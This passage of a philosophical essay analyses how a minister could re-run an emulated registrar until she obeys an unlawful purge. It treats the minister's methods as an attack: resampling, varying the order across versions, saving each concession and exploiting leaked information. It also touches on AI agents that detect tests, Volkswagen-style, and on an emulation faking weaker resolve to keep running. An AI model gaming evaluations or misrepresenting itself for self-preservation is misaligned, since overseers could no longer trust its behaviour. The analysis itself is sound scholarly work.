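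What each run can do also differs from what all the runs can do together. The philosopher Timothy O'Connor, whom Bernáth and Tőzsér discuss, says that if he has an 80 per cent chance of joining his students at the pub, he can still resist or go along on any given evening. Bernáth and Tőzsér reply that if he really settled every outcome, he would also settle the proportion of evenings he went, and the 80 per cent would explain nothing. *A New Role for Rollbacks* makes a related argument, treating the tiny chance of a very different overall pattern as a sign that the ability to act otherwise on one occasion isn't worth much. With *q* at 1 per cent, each of 3,000 registrars can refuse, but the chance that they all do is less than one in ten trillion, so the minister is almost certain to get a signature.

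Pruss (2022) argues that a settled proportion doesn't count against a person's control. Over many replays, the answers could settle at some proportion, always be the same, or never settle. He thinks that identical answers would count against control, and that answers which never settled would count against it or be neutral. Evidence can't support the same conclusion whatever happens, so a settled proportion must be neutral or count in favour. Anyone who shares Dennett's view of Luther will reject the claim that identical answers count against control.

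I think the minister can fairly say that the registrar made the decision, but not that it shows what she would decide. That distinction matters if the law requires her signature so that the outcome depends on her judgement, but it doesn't stop the names from coming off the roll.

### How many runs it takes

The probability that one run refuses is 1 − *q*. If the runs are independent, the probability that all *N* of them refuse is (1 − *q*)<sup>*N*</sup>, so the probability of at least one yes is

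1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*N*</sup>

If the chance of a signature on each run, *q*, is 1 per cent, 69 runs give an even chance of at least one signature and 299 runs give a 95 per cent chance. At one hour a run, 299 runs would take twelve and a half days on one machine, or an hour on 299 machines. A living official with the same chance of obeying, who received one such order a year, would take a century, on average, to obey one.

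When *q* is small, the number of runs needed for a 95 per cent chance is about 3 divided by *q*.

| Compliance rate | Runs for a 95 per cent chance of a yes | Time on 1,000 machines at one hour a run |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 29 | 1 hour |
| 1 per cent | 299 | 1 hour |
| 0.1 per cent | 2,995 | 3 hours |
| One in a million | about 3 million | about 4 months |
| One in a billion | about 3 billion | about 340 years |

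The view that refusal can be waited out is very strong for compliance rates above about one in a million, but weakens quickly below that. The crude model of 10,000 voting neurons gave rates from 42 per cent to far less than one in 10<sup>20</sup>, depending on the strength of the conviction, so it doesn't show where in the table the registrar belongs. Experiments on how much people's decisions vary give a better idea of the range.

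The minister can use the same formula to work out what he can learn from failure. Suppose he makes 3,000 runs and the registrar refuses in all of them. If *q* were 0.1 per cent, the chance of this would be only 5 per cent, so *q* is probably below 0.1 per cent. But if *q* were one in a million, the chance would be 99.7 per cent, and no number of refusals can show that *q* is zero.

How far the refusals should discourage him depends on what he thought possible to start with. If he gives even odds to her always refusing and to her obeying 1 per cent of the time, then after 299 refusals the odds are about 20 to 1, or 95 per cent, that she always refuses. If the alternative had been that she obeys one time in 10,000, the same 299 refusals would have moved him only from 50 per cent to 51.

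Suppose two ministers have each seen 3,000 refusals. The first began by treating every value of *q* between 0 and 1 as equally likely, and he should still put the chance of a yes in the next 3,000 runs at about even. The second began by giving a 50 per cent probability to *q* being exactly zero and spread the rest evenly, and he should put the chance at about one in 6,000. They disagree because the first minister ruled out from the start that the mind would never sign. Someone who is sure that everyone cracks eventually can go on believing it after any number of refusals, just as a defender of moral incapacity can explain away any single yes.

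### Changing the order between runs

These figures all apply to a single setting, and repeating a run in the wrong setting wastes machine time. Suppose the minister has drafted 100 versions of the order. In one of them *q* is 10 per cent and in the other 99 it is zero, but he doesn't know which is which. If he picks one version at random and runs it 3,000 times, his chance of getting a yes is about 1 per cent, because he will almost certainly get one if he picked the right version and never will if he didn't. If he instead runs each version 30 times, which takes the same 3,000 runs, his chance is 1 − 0.9<sup>30</sup>, or about 96 per cent.

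The minister who uses one wording for all 3,000 runs may feel that he has been thorough, but the wording decides the result, so he learns a great deal about that wording and nothing about the other 99.

Schlosser's answer to Buchak helps explain why the setting would matter so much. He argues that reasons tend to influence a rational person in line with how strong she thinks they are. Alice's reasons for telling the truth therefore raise the chance that she will tell it, before she has decided anything. The registrar's good reasons for refusing keep *q* low on Monday, and a message that changed those reasons would change *q* too.

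If the minister varied nine features of the order, such as who sends it, what legal ground it cites and how many names it lists, and wrote ten forms of each, he would have a billion versions to try, which is Christiano's figure. He could also use what he learned from earlier runs. Christiano points out that a mind returned to an earlier state may have given away information that it doesn't remember giving. If the registrar mentions in one run that she trusts a certain judge, the minister can attach that judge's opinion to the next version of the order, and she won't know why it is there. If he has saved her every morning for a year, he can try the versions on 365 copies of her, including some saved after a bad night's sleep.

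This kind of search would work even on an emulation with no randomness. Each setting would then have a *q* of either 0 or 1, and one run would show which. The search fails only if the emulation refuses in every setting. Christiano's warning is therefore a problem both for people who believe in chance and for people who think character settles everything.

### Saving each concession

Christiano's attacker finds one lapse and then escalates. How much this helps depends on how many things the registrar has to agree to. Suppose the purge takes ten steps, such as opening the file, accepting the list and approving each batch of names, and she agrees to each step half the time. If the minister has to start again from eight o'clock whenever she refuses, the chance that she agrees to all ten steps in one attempt is 1 in 1,024. He'll need about 1,024 attempts on average. Because many of them end early,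 they add up to about 2,046 steps.

If the minister saves a snapshot each time she agrees, then when she refuses at step seven he can restore her to the end of step six and try again. Each step takes two tries on average, so the whole purge takes about 20. With twenty steps instead of ten, he would need more than a million attempts if he started over after every refusal, but only about 40 tries at single steps if he saved his progress. Splitting an order into many small decisions normally protects against abuse because each one gives somebody another chance to object, but when progress is saved, each extra step adds only about two tries.

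The same method could work within a single decision. McCall and Lowe describe deliberation as a process in which the probability of each choice rises and falls continuously until the end. Suppose the registrar signs only if she first wonders whether the list might be right, then drafts a question instead of a refusal, and then accepts the reply. If each step has a 1 in 100 chance once the previous one has happened, getting a signature would take about a million runs. If the minister could see her drafts, save her after each step and continue from there, he would need only about 300 partial runs. Engineers use a similar method, called splitting, to estimate the odds of rare failures.

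Saving isn't always an advantage. A registrar may agree to step one having decided that it commits her to nothing and that she'll go no further. If so, a snapshot of her at that point has a *q* of zero for step two. The minister would have to notice this and go back, or keep several different snapshots from each step in case one leads nowhere.

The registrar who finishes the purge will remember agreeing to all ten requests and never refusing, although versions of her refused about ten times along the way. Her memories are accurate, but the minister chose which ones she would have, so if she reflects on her behaviour, she'll probably conclude that she never had much of an objection.

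### What the calculations assume

The runs have to be independent, which means that the result of one doesn't change the probability of any result in another. If the minister forgets to change the random seed, all hundred runs will be identical. If he does change it, a restored registrar meets the condition better than any living person could, because she doesn't remember earlier attempts, which might otherwise make her more stubborn or wear her down. But restoring her also removes the effect of prolonged questioning, and a prisoner under interrogation may break because the questions have gone on for days. The minister can get that effect back by making each run longer.

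Even if the runs are independent, the minister is also uncertain about *q*, which is the same in every run. If he thinks she is equally likely to be a fixed refuser or to have a 1 per cent chance of saying yes in each run, his chance of a yes in 299 runs is about 48 per cent, not 95. More runs can't raise it above 50 per cent.

The calculations also assume that *q* is above zero. Accidents such as a misread message would make that true, but they would help the minister little if the purge takes ten steps and she has time to notice and restore the names. He needs her to agree and keep complying until the purge is done, which may happen much less often than an accident. And if a mind can decide in advance how it will answer in every run, *q* may depend on her decision rather than being fixed like the bias of a coin.

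Finally, the minister has to recognise when the registrar has obeyed. For the electoral roll this is simple, because a program can check whether the names have gone and then stop the machines. It's harder if the order is to write a persuasive legal opinion, or to investigate an opponent and report her findings. Somebody has to read the results, and at ten minutes each, 2,995 reports would take about 500 hours. He also can't tell by looking whether a registrar who appears to obey really has.

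## The view that a mind can adopt refusal as a policy across all its runs

The registrar may have heard of snapshots and guess that the minister is running her many times. She can then ask what every run of her ought to do, which makes her compliance rate partly her own choice. People who trace refusal to character or to chance instead treat that rate as a fact for the minister to discover. Guessing that she is being rerun also gives the registrar a reason to sign.

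### The argument for giving in

The minister could start a thousand copies of the registrar from eight o'clock and tell each one that he needs a single signature, that he will delete every copy that refuses, and that he will spare every copy that signs. One copy's refusal would then keep the names on the roll only if the other 999 also refused. If any of them signed, the names would come off anyway, and her refusal would end her run without protecting anyone.

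She might refuse anyway because she won't do the wrong thing herself, a reason that doesn't depend on what happens in the other runs. That reason is a little harder to rely on here than in ordinary life, since the copy that signs will have her memories and use her name.

A registrar who judges by results has to estimate what the others will do. Suppose she would accept deletion for at least a one in ten chance of saving the roll. If she thinks each of the others is 99.8 per cent likely to refuse, the chance that all 999 do so is about 14 per cent, and she refuses. At 99.7 per cent, the chance is about 5 per cent, and she signs. The other copies have the same facts and values, so if they all start from 99.7 per cent, they all sign, though each expected only a few to do so. If they all start from 99.8 per cent, they all refuse, which makes the higher estimate self-fulfilling.

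Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, describes a game invented by his friend Bob Wolf, a mathematician. Twenty former classmates sit in separate cubicles, each with a button. Anyone who pushes gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who held back get nothing. Hofstadter thought it obvious that nobody should push, but Wolf said he would push even if the other players were all logicians. Hofstadter then saw how a careful thinker could reach Wolf's answer. She suspects that one player might waver, notices that the suspicion has made her waver, and concludes that everybody is wavering. Hofstadter calls this "reverberant doubt". He guessed that a group of slow thinkers might do better, because quick thinkers reach that conclusion sooner.

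The minister's offer is weaker if he plans to spare only one of the copies that sign. A copy that expects ten others to sign has about a one in eleven chance of surviving if she signs too, so the more convinced she is that refusing is futile because others will sign, the less she gains by signing. He can fix this by running the copies one at a time, stopping when one signs, and sparing her.

### Runs that reason alike

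Hofstadter's reply to this kind of despair came from an experiment. In 1983 he wrote to twenty friends and asked each to choose, without consulting anyone, whether to cooperate with or defect against the other nineteen. In each pairing, two cooperators would earn $3 each, two defectors would earn $1 each, and a defector facing a cooperator would take $5 and leave the other with nothing. If everyone cooperated, each would earn $57, and if everyone defected, each would earn $19, but any single player earns more by defecting, whatever the rest do.

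Hofstadter argued that if reasoning determines the answer, everyone who reasons well will reach the same one. Two schoolchildren on opposite coasts who divide 507 by 13 both get 39, though neither influences the other. So the players should expect to give the same answer and ask which shared answer pays best. He called people who think this way, and who count on the others to do so, superrational. Fourteen of his friends defected and earned $43 each, and the six who cooperated earned $15 each. One defector, Sidney Nagel, had lost sleep over the decision but could not dismiss the thought that his choice would not affect anyone else's.

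The friends were clever in different ways, and some cooperated for reasons of their own (one didn't want a magazine to record him as a defector). Copies from one snapshot fit the argument much better because they have the same memories and habits of thought and read the same message. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) formalizes the argument for AI agents. An agent that treats itself as separate from its surroundings defects against an exact copy, but if its model of the world includes itself, it can treat its own choice as information about what the copy will choose, which gives it a reason to cooperate.

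Decision theorists have disagreed about this step since 1969, when Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem. A predictor shows someone two boxes. She can see $1,000 in one. The other holds $1 million if he predicted that she would take only that box, and nothing if he predicted that she would take both. Evidential decision theorists treat a choice as evidence about the prediction, so they take one box if the predictor is right more than about 50.05 per cent of the time. Causal decision theorists consider only what a choice causes, and they take both because the money is already in place. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* describes the evidential argument for cooperating with a sufficiently similar opponent, which is that cooperating makes it more likely that the opponent cooperates too.

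Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, defends the causal answer for any predictor who could exist today, and extends it to games like the one Hofstadter sent his friends. On the usual assumptions about what players want, he thinks they should defect. A causal thinker among the registrars would likewise take the other copies' answers as given, but she need not sign. If she expects all the others to refuse, her signature alone would ruin the roll, so she has causal grounds to refuse too. She does what she expects the others to do, while an evidential thinker can ask which of the two outcomes she prefers.

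Neal also makes an exception for nearly perfect predictors, which he argues would have to simulate the chooser's thoughts. If the simulation is conscious, the chooser can't tell whether she is the person or the simulation, and if she is the simulation, her choice causes the prediction. Neal therefore thinks causal theorists should take one box in that case. Similarly, if the minister makes ten trial runs and drops the plan when all ten refuse, a registrar who may be in one of the trials has an ordinary causal reason to refuse.

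### How firm the policy has to be

Other theorists place the choice earlier. In updateless decision theory, for example, an agent follows the plan it would have chosen before learning which situation it was in. The registrar would choose one probability of refusing, *r*, for all *N* runs, and the minister would get the signature with probability 1 − *r*<sup>*N*</sup>, as calculated earlier.

With a thousand runs and an *r* of 99.9 per cent, the probability that she obeys at least once is about 63 per cent. At 99 per cent he is almost certain to succeed, and at 99.99 per cent his chance falls to about 10 per cent. To hold it to 5 per cent, she could obey no more than about once in 20,000 runs, or once in 20 million if he ran her a million times. Going from refusing half the time to refusing 99 per cent of the time would take great strength of character and would gain the voters almost nothing.

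The plan also leads to deletions, and how much they matter depends on how she regards the copies. If each registrar minds only her own deletion, a shared policy of refusing is worth adopting whenever she cares more about the roll than about one run. If she minds the other deletions just as much, a thousand refusals mean a thousand deletions, and refusing is worthwhile only if she values the roll at more than a thousand runs. A registrar who would give up her own run for a one in ten chance of saving the roll might value it at only ten runs. In that case, thinking for all the runs at once would lead her to sign. Someone who regards deletion as losing a morning's memories will accept the deletions much more easily than someone who regards it as death.

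The roll has to be worth even more to her if her copies sometimes slip and sign. If she can refuse with at most 99.9 per cent reliability, it has to be worth about 2,700 runs to her, because most of the time some copy will sign and those that refuse will be deleted for nothing. At 99 per cent, it has to be worth about 23 million. On these assumptions, whenever some mixture of refusing and signing beats always signing, one with more refusal does better still, so the best plan is either to refuse as reliably as she can or to sign every time.

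### The absent-minded driver

Game theorists studied choices by people who forget earlier choices well before anyone applied the idea to emulations. Piccione and Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997) describes a man in a bar planning his drive home. Home is at the second motorway exit and worth 4 to him. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and passing both leads to a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and he won't remember whether he has already passed one, so he can't plan to take the second.

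If he always exits he gets 0, and if he never does he gets 1. He can do better by leaving it to chance. If he drives on with probability *p* at each exit, the plan is worth

4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*<sup>2</sup>

which is greatest when *p* is 2/3. He then exits one time in three and gets 4/3 on average.

When the driver reaches an exit, he learns nothing new, because he always knew he would reach one. Under his plan he reaches the first exit every time and the second two times in three, so he believes he is at the first with probability 3/5. If he uses that belief to recalculate the best *p*, his probability of driving on, he gets 1/3, so he now wants to exit twice as often as he had planned. The only plan he would not want to revise at an exit is to exit with probability 5/9, which is worth about 1.19, less than the plan he made in the bar.

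Aumann, Hart and Perry reply in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that planning and acting involve different considerations but are not inconsistent with each other. *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox* proposes avoiding the paradox by describing the problem so that the driver never meets the same decision point twice on one journey. Piccione and Rubinstein had no firm view about the solution, though they thought it obvious that the driver should keep to his plan.

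The driver who ends up at 5/9 assumes that whatever he decides now he will also decide at the other exit. If he instead takes the other choice as fixed by the original plan, then exiting and driving on are each worth 8/5, and he has no reason to depart from the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that, in general, someone following the best plan never gains by changing one choice while the others stay fixed. The same is true of some bad plans, which can be improved only by changing several choices together.

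*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this one-change test to define a causal decision theory equilibrium. The paper searches for such equilibria because the best plan is too hard to compute in large problems. Refusing in every run passes the test if the registrar cares enough about the roll, but so does signing in every run. A causal thinker who starts with the plan to sign will keep it, even though refusing in every run would be better, because changing her choice in a single run wouldn't improve the outcome.

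Randomising helps the driver because he needs to do different things at two exits that look alike. The registrar needs to do the same thing in every run, so any randomness in her answer helps the minister.

### Games in which one player can simulate another

The minister might run a copy only to find out how she would answer, before deciding whether to send the real order. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) analyses games of this kind. In its main example, Alice is considering letting a company's AI assistant manage her savings of $100,000. An honest assistant would earn $50,000, which Alice and the company would share, but the company may have told it to steal everything. If Alice cannot simulate the assistant, she expects theft and declines. If she can pay $7,000 to simulate it first, there is a second equilibrium (a pair of strategies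 that neither side gains by changing alone). In this equilibrium, the company cheats 7 per cent of the time and Alice simulates the assistant five times in six. On average, she gains $16,250 and the company gains $25,000.

If somebody pays Alice to test the other player, she always does, and the paper proves that the game then works as if the other player moved first and she responded. The tested player can therefore commit to a move by being predictable, which can hurt the tester. In one of the paper's games, the tester gets 2 and the other player gets 1. Once testing is free or subsidised, the other player can switch to a move that would otherwise be a mistake, knowing that the tester will see it and adapt, and the payoffs become 1 and 2. A registrar who refuses in every run has committed herself in the same way. Once the minister finds this out, the only options are to drop the order or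 take it to somebody else.

The same paper also proves that when one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, being able to simulate the other player never leaves the simulator worse off. The registrar therefore benefits from being predictable only if there are some outcomes that she and the minister both prefer to others, for example because neither wants a thousand wasted runs.

These proofs assume that a test reveals the exact move, including the result of any random choice. In *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024) suppose instead that a test reveals only the odds. In a similar investment game, the player who sends the robot is tempted to send one that cooperates 99 per cent of the time instead of always, since Alice will still trust it. He can keep lowering the rate to just over 83 per cent, where she barely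 breaks even and can't recover the cost of the test. She then stops testing, and the only equilibrium left is the one in which she walks away. Kovařík and colleagues prove that this kind of simulation doesn't help in any game where the tested player sees the tester's move before acting, as the registrar sees the order. It can still help in games where Alice can choose to trust the robot with less.

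If the registrar shaved her odds of refusing in the same way, to 99 per cent, she would do nearly as well as by always refusing, provided the minister asked her only once. The tested player in these games also acts only once after the test. But a minister who can re-run her can learn her odds and then keep trying until he gets the answer he wants.

Players who simulate one another don't always end up cooperating either. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) proves that when players jointly simulate their own encounter, and can run further simulations inside it, the result is equivalent to playing the same game repeatedly. Repeated play can sustain better or worse outcomes than a single round.

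### Which run is this?

A registrar deciding what to do may also wonder whether she has faced the order before. If *q* is 1 per cent and the minister restores her after each refusal until she signs, he will need 100 runs on average. In about 99 of every 100 runs she refuses and is discarded, and only one in 100 is the first.

How confident she should be that she is in a repeat depends on a disputed question about how to form beliefs. Piccione and Rubinstein describe two rules for someone who can't tell one run from another. On the rule they prefer, she weights each possible history's initial probability by the number of runs it contains, so her probability of being in the first run is 1 per cent. On the other, she divides each history's initial probability equally among its runs. Histories in which the minister succeeds at once then count for more, and her probability of being in the first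 run is nearly 5 per cent.

Under both rules, she is probably in a repeat if she knows the minister is re-running her, but the rules give different probabilities when she doesn't know. Suppose that 99 ministers in 100 send an order once, and the other restores her until she signs, which takes 100 visits on average. Registrars then read the order 199 times on average, 100 of them under the bad minister. If she counts visits, she should put the probability that she is in a repeat at about a half. If she splits each history's probability among its visits, the probability that she has the bad minister stays at 1 per cent, and the probability of a repeat is slightly lower than that.

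Piccione and Rubinstein offer a betting argument against splitting. A forgetful person makes a decision once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails. If she splits, she gives heads a probability of one half each time, so she will accept a bet that wins $1.10 on heads and loses $1 on tails. But she will accept it twice after tails, so she wins $1.10 half the time and loses $2 the other half.

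She can avoid this if she reasons as Hofstadter recommends. She knows that accepting once after tails means accepting twice, so she compares $1.10 with $2 and declines. Rules for belief therefore have to fit rules for choice. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) pairs causal decision theory with a version of counting visits, and evidential decision theory with a version of leaving each history's odds unchanged. The two pairings agree whenever nobody faces the same decision twice on one path. A registrar with a settled policy doesn't need to take a side, because she will give the same answer in the first run and in every repeat.

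### Noise, persuasion and lawful orders

A resolution to refuse is a state of the same noisy brain as the mind's other intentions, so it can fail in some run just as they can. Sincerity isn't enough to prevent this. In Cogley's example, Jan had resolved always to help but did so only half the time. Copies that reason alike decide alike only to the extent that their reasoning determines the decision. The minister is looking for the run in which something else determines it, such as a lapse of attention or a wave of fear.

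If the registrar adopts the policy at nine o'clock, the minister can restore her from a snapshot taken at eight. The policy survives only if she adopted it before the earliest snapshot, perhaps before the scan, or if she can be relied on to reach it afresh whenever the order arrives. Hofstadter's argument needs the second possibility, which gives the minister a chance to influence her reasoning. He can claim that 400 copies have already signed, or offer her a clever exception, and he can try a different argument on each run until one works. The policy also doesn't protect her from a forged list of deaths.

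The minister also decides how much the registrar knows about her situation. If she doesn't know that he is re-running her, she can't be tempted by the argument for giving in or draw strength from thinking about the other runs. He will tell her if trial runs show that the knowledge makes her despair, and keep it from her if it makes her firmer, unless she has access to records he doesn't control.

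The registrar could try to protect herself by refusing whenever she suspects a repeated run. If she counts visits, she would suspect a repeat about half the time even if only one minister in 100 was abusing her. Most of her work is lawful, and refusing it would leave dead voters on the roll and real complaints unanswered. A controller may also have an honest reason to repeat a run, such as testing. Tewolde and colleagues note that institutions already test AI agents in simulated settings, and that the tests mean little if the agent can tell it is being tested. They compare such an agent to the Volkswagen diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests. A better policy would depend on what the order asks for, and would require stronger evidence for removing thousands of voters than for removing one.

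### A mind that nobody runs

If the minister knows that she will refuse in every run, he has no reason to start any of them to get her signature. Her signature is then not used against the voters, and nobody deletes a thousand copies of her. A causal decision theorist can welcome this outcome as readily as Hofstadter can, because her reputation for refusing causes the minister to leave her alone.

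But the minister also decides whether she runs at all. He may leave her snapshot in storage and start an emulation of somebody else. She would then lose her lawful work and all her future runs, including the one in which he would have sent the order. An emulation who wants above all to go on running therefore has a motive to seem a little less firm in her refusal than she is.

He also needs reason to believe she will keep to her policy. A registrar who would sign in the fortieth run can still announce that she will never sign. Her record of refusals is better evidence, but it can't rule out that she would sign in a rare run, and if his machines are cheap enough he may decide to keep re-running her in case she does.

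## How much one person's decisions vary between repetitions and between settings

How long the minister should keep re-running the registrar depends on *q*, her chance of obeying in any one run. Nobody has measured *q* for anyone, but neuroscientists have measured how far a small disturbance spreads in a living brain, and psychologists have given the same people the same choice more than once. Psychologists have also run many experiments in which an authority orders someone to hurt somebody else. Nearly all of these obedience experiments compare different people, while *q* concerns repeated decisions by one person, so they are less relevant than they look.

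### What one extra spike does

By changing the random seed, the minister changes when neurons in the registrar's model send out electrical pulses, or spikes. In *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding in cortex*, London, Roth and colleagues (2010) estimated that one extra spike in one neuron led to about 28 extra spikes among the neurons it connects to. They used recordings from inside neurons in the barrel cortex of living rats, a region that handles signals from the whiskers.

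If each of those 28 had the same effect, the fifth round would contain more than 17 million extra spikes. Total activity doesn't grow this fast, because some neurons suppress others, but the exact pattern of firing soon stops resembling what it would have been without the first extra spike. Two registrars who start from the same snapshot with different seeds would probably differ in almost every spike before they finished reading the order.

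London and colleagues concluded that the cortex probably uses mainly a rate code, in which the information lies in how often neurons fire and not in exactly when. A brain this noisy can't depend on the exact timing of spikes unless it also produces large, fast surges of input that stand out from the noise, and they rarely saw such surges. This should worry the minister, because different patterns of spikes can produce the same overall firing rate, so re-runs that differ in their individual spikes may still end in the same refusal.

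*Causal Inference and Explaining Away in a Spiking Network* describes a network model with far more neurons than it needs to represent a stimulus, so many different firing patterns can represent the same stimulus. Individual neurons fire very irregularly, but the representation stays stable over time. If the registrar's brain represents "these voters are alive" in a similar way, a new random seed will change the spikes but not the belief.

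A single neuron can sometimes matter, though. In *Optimal detection of single-cell stimulation in large random networks of integrate-and-fire neurons*, Bernardi and Lindner (2017) discuss experiments in which stimulating one cell in the barrel cortex influenced an awake rat's behavior, which they call highly surprising if only averages over large populations carry information. Their simulations could match the rats' performance if the readout of the network's activity gave slightly more weight to certain neurons, a bias they treat as a stand-in for the rats' training. So the effect of one spike depends partly on which neurons the rest of the brain has learned to give more weight.

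A spike's effect may also depend on whether it was triggered or arose naturally. Farrell and Toyoizumi (2026), in *Decodability, sensitivity, and criticality measured through single-neuron perturbations*, describe new work by Ribeiro and colleagues, who used light to make single neurons fire and compared the effects with those of natural spikes. They could tell from the surrounding activity which neuron had fired much more easily when they had triggered the spike. The bursts of activity that followed also grew differently with the number of starting spikes, and nobody yet knows why. Triggered spikes may therefore be a poor guide to the brain's own noise, which a modeller would want to copy.

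All this work compares one brain with itself, but none of it measures decisions. It fits the earlier model of 10,000 voting neurons, in which noise rarely changes the outcome unless a person's reasons are nearly balanced. If that model is roughly right, people who face the same choice twice should often reverse themselves when the choice is close, but rarely when it is clear.

### The same choice again

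Researchers have been repeating choices between gambles for more than seventy years. In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky showed people ten pairs of gambles twenty times each, mixed in with other questions, and many of them gave different answers to the same question. In 1994 the economists John Hey and Chris Orme gave eighty people the same hundred choices on two occasions, and about one answer in four changed. These studies compare people with themselves, but they show little about conscience, because the gambles in a pair are often worth about the same and it isn't wrong to switch between them.

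People can also get better at such choices with practice, which a restored registrar does not get. In Dohmen and Gerasimou's *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2025), 308 people chose from the same 15 menus of lotteries five times without feedback. Significantly more of them chose as rational choice theory predicts at the end than at the beginning.

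Moral judgements seem steadier. In 2017 Erik Helzer and colleagues asked people whether it was right to sacrifice something valuable in five dilemmas, and asked them again at least eight days later. The correlation between each person's average answers the two times was 0.66, which the researchers called highly consistent. But the minister would want to know how often people changed sides, and a correlation doesn't show that.

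Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2023), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, gave 288 people six stories in which someone could cause one death to save five people. In one, a man can make a noise that draws a shark away from five swimmers and towards a sixth. People rated each act on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it", and rated it again six to eight days later. On average 14 per cent of the ratings crossed the midpoint, from 8 per cent for a dilemma about organ transplants to 20 per cent for one about gas. The average change in those ratings was about three and a half points.

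A reversal rate can be turned into something like *q*, with a catch. If someone gives her less usual answer with probability *p*, independently each time, her answers on two occasions will differ with probability

2*p*(1 − *p*)

A 14 per cent reversal rate fits a population in which everyone departs from their usual answer about 7.6 per cent of the time. It fits equally well if 72 per cent of people never vary and the other 28 per cent are equally likely to give either answer each time. By re-running a mind that refused, the minister would easily get obedience from anyone in the first population, but in the second he would fail with the 72 per cent who never vary.

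In the first two sessions, 46 per cent of people took the same side on all six dilemmas both times, and only about 5 per cent changed sides on three or more. More than half had at least one dilemma on which they could decide either way, so the reversals didn't come from a small group of waverers. The minister would have to know whether the purge was such a dilemma for the registrar.

### Easy cases and hard ones

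The best evidence on how much one person's decisions vary comes from studies that repeat a choice many times. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as how many years of life they would gain and how many elderly relatives depended on them. In the larger of two studies, participants could answer in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the patients' sides swapped and the features reordered to make the repeats harder to recognise.

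Three of the six comparisons were easy, and nearly everyone chose the same patient. The 52 people in the analysis gave about 900 answers to each comparison, and in each easy one only about three to seven answers (0.3 to 0.8 per cent) favoured the other patient. In the three hard comparisons, people departed from their own more frequent choice 12 to 14 per cent of the time on average. Some never did, and others split their answers evenly. Only five of the 52 were consistent in all six comparisons.

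People varied most when a choice was close by their own standards. Boerstler and colleagues used each person's other answers to estimate how much weight they gave each feature, and therefore how far apart they would rate the two patients. On the hard comparisons, people changed their answers more often when this gap was smaller. The voting model of a noisy brain predicts this pattern.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with more people and more complicated patients. They started with 1,410 participants and analysed the 404 who completed at least three sessions and passed every attention check. On average, participants changed their answers about 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the comparison, and they again did so least often on the easiest comparisons.

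### Changes of mind, lapses and hypothetical lives

A different answer on a later day may mean that the person has changed her mind, wasn't paying attention, or never had a settled answer. The cause matters to the minister because a registrar restored to eight o'clock has had no time to change her mind. If most reversals came from a week's reflection, restoring her would not produce them.

Most of the reversals probably didn't come from reflection. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong brought 241 of their participants back for a third session, about a week after the second. If people had been persuaded by reasons, their new opinions should have lasted, but someone who had reversed once had about five times the odds of reversing again. Independent lapses would produce a similar pattern, because a person who gives an unusual answer one week usually returns to her normal one the next. Participants who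 said that thinking or talking about the dilemmas had changed their minds accounted for less than a fifth of the reversals. That figure is rough, because people often misreport why they changed.

Inattention doesn't explain much either. The researchers in all three studies excluded people who failed attention checks. When Boerstler and colleagues removed answers that took less than nine seconds, people's remaining answers were no more consistent. On the hard comparisons, unusual answers took a median of eight seconds and usual ones six, which suggests that people who give unusual answers are often struggling with the question. Participants also had to confirm each choice, and they went back less than 2 per cent of the time, so they can't have noticed many slips.

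Keswani and colleagues found that some participants kept the same priorities but applied them inconsistently, while others kept changing how much weight they gave each feature. The steadiest participants relied more and more on whichever feature they cared about most, perhaps because they had worked out what they thought or because they were tired. The researchers conclude that choices alone don't reveal why a person changed.

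A more serious limitation is that the decisions didn't affect whether any real patient got a kidney. The participants were members of the public who spent around nine seconds on each decision, and they might have answered more carefully and consistently in a hospital. They might also have been less consistent there, since frightened people can act out of character, like the women in the job interview experiment who had expected to refuse harassing questions. Paying participants doesn't settle this, because the stakes of a gamble for a few dollars are far lower than those of a purge.

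The kidney studies also gave participants no order to obey or refuse, since nobody told them which patient to choose. *Conflict experience and resolution underlying obedience to authority* (2023) defines obedience as giving in, after feeling conflicted, to a legitimate authority whose demand the person sees as immoral. The studies show how often a person's moral opinion changes without such pressure.

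### Milgram's experiments and the effect of the setting

The minister does push, and the best evidence on pushing comes from experiments that the psychologist Stanley Milgram ran at Yale from August 1961 to May 1962. A volunteer, called the teacher, tested another man's memory of word pairs and had to punish each mistake with an electric shock. The machine had 30 switches, which rose in 15-volt steps to 450 volts. The other man, the learner, was working for Milgram and received no shocks. In the standard version he cried out from the next room, demanded at 150 volts to be let out, and eventually went silent. If the teacher hesitated, an experimenter told him to go on. Milgram counted a teacher as obedient if he reached 450 volts.

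Milgram ran 23 versions of his obedience experiment, though most accounts mention only a few. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) analysed the 21 in which obeying meant going to the end. Of the 740 participants, 43.6 per cent obeyed, but the rate varied greatly between versions.

| What Milgram arranged | Obeyed to the end | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher reads the questions while someone else gives the shocks | 37 of 40 | 92.5 per cent |
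| Two fellow teachers, both actors, urge him to continue | 29 of 40 | 72.5 per cent |
| Standard version, with the learner in the next room | 25 of 40 | 62.5 per cent |
| The learner sits in the same room | 16 of 40 | 40 per cent |
| The teacher holds the learner's hand on the shock plate | 12 of 40 | 30 per cent |
| The experimenter leaves and can be reached by telephone | 9 of 40 | 22.5 per cent |
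| The learner is the teacher's friend or relative | 3 of 20 | 15 per cent |
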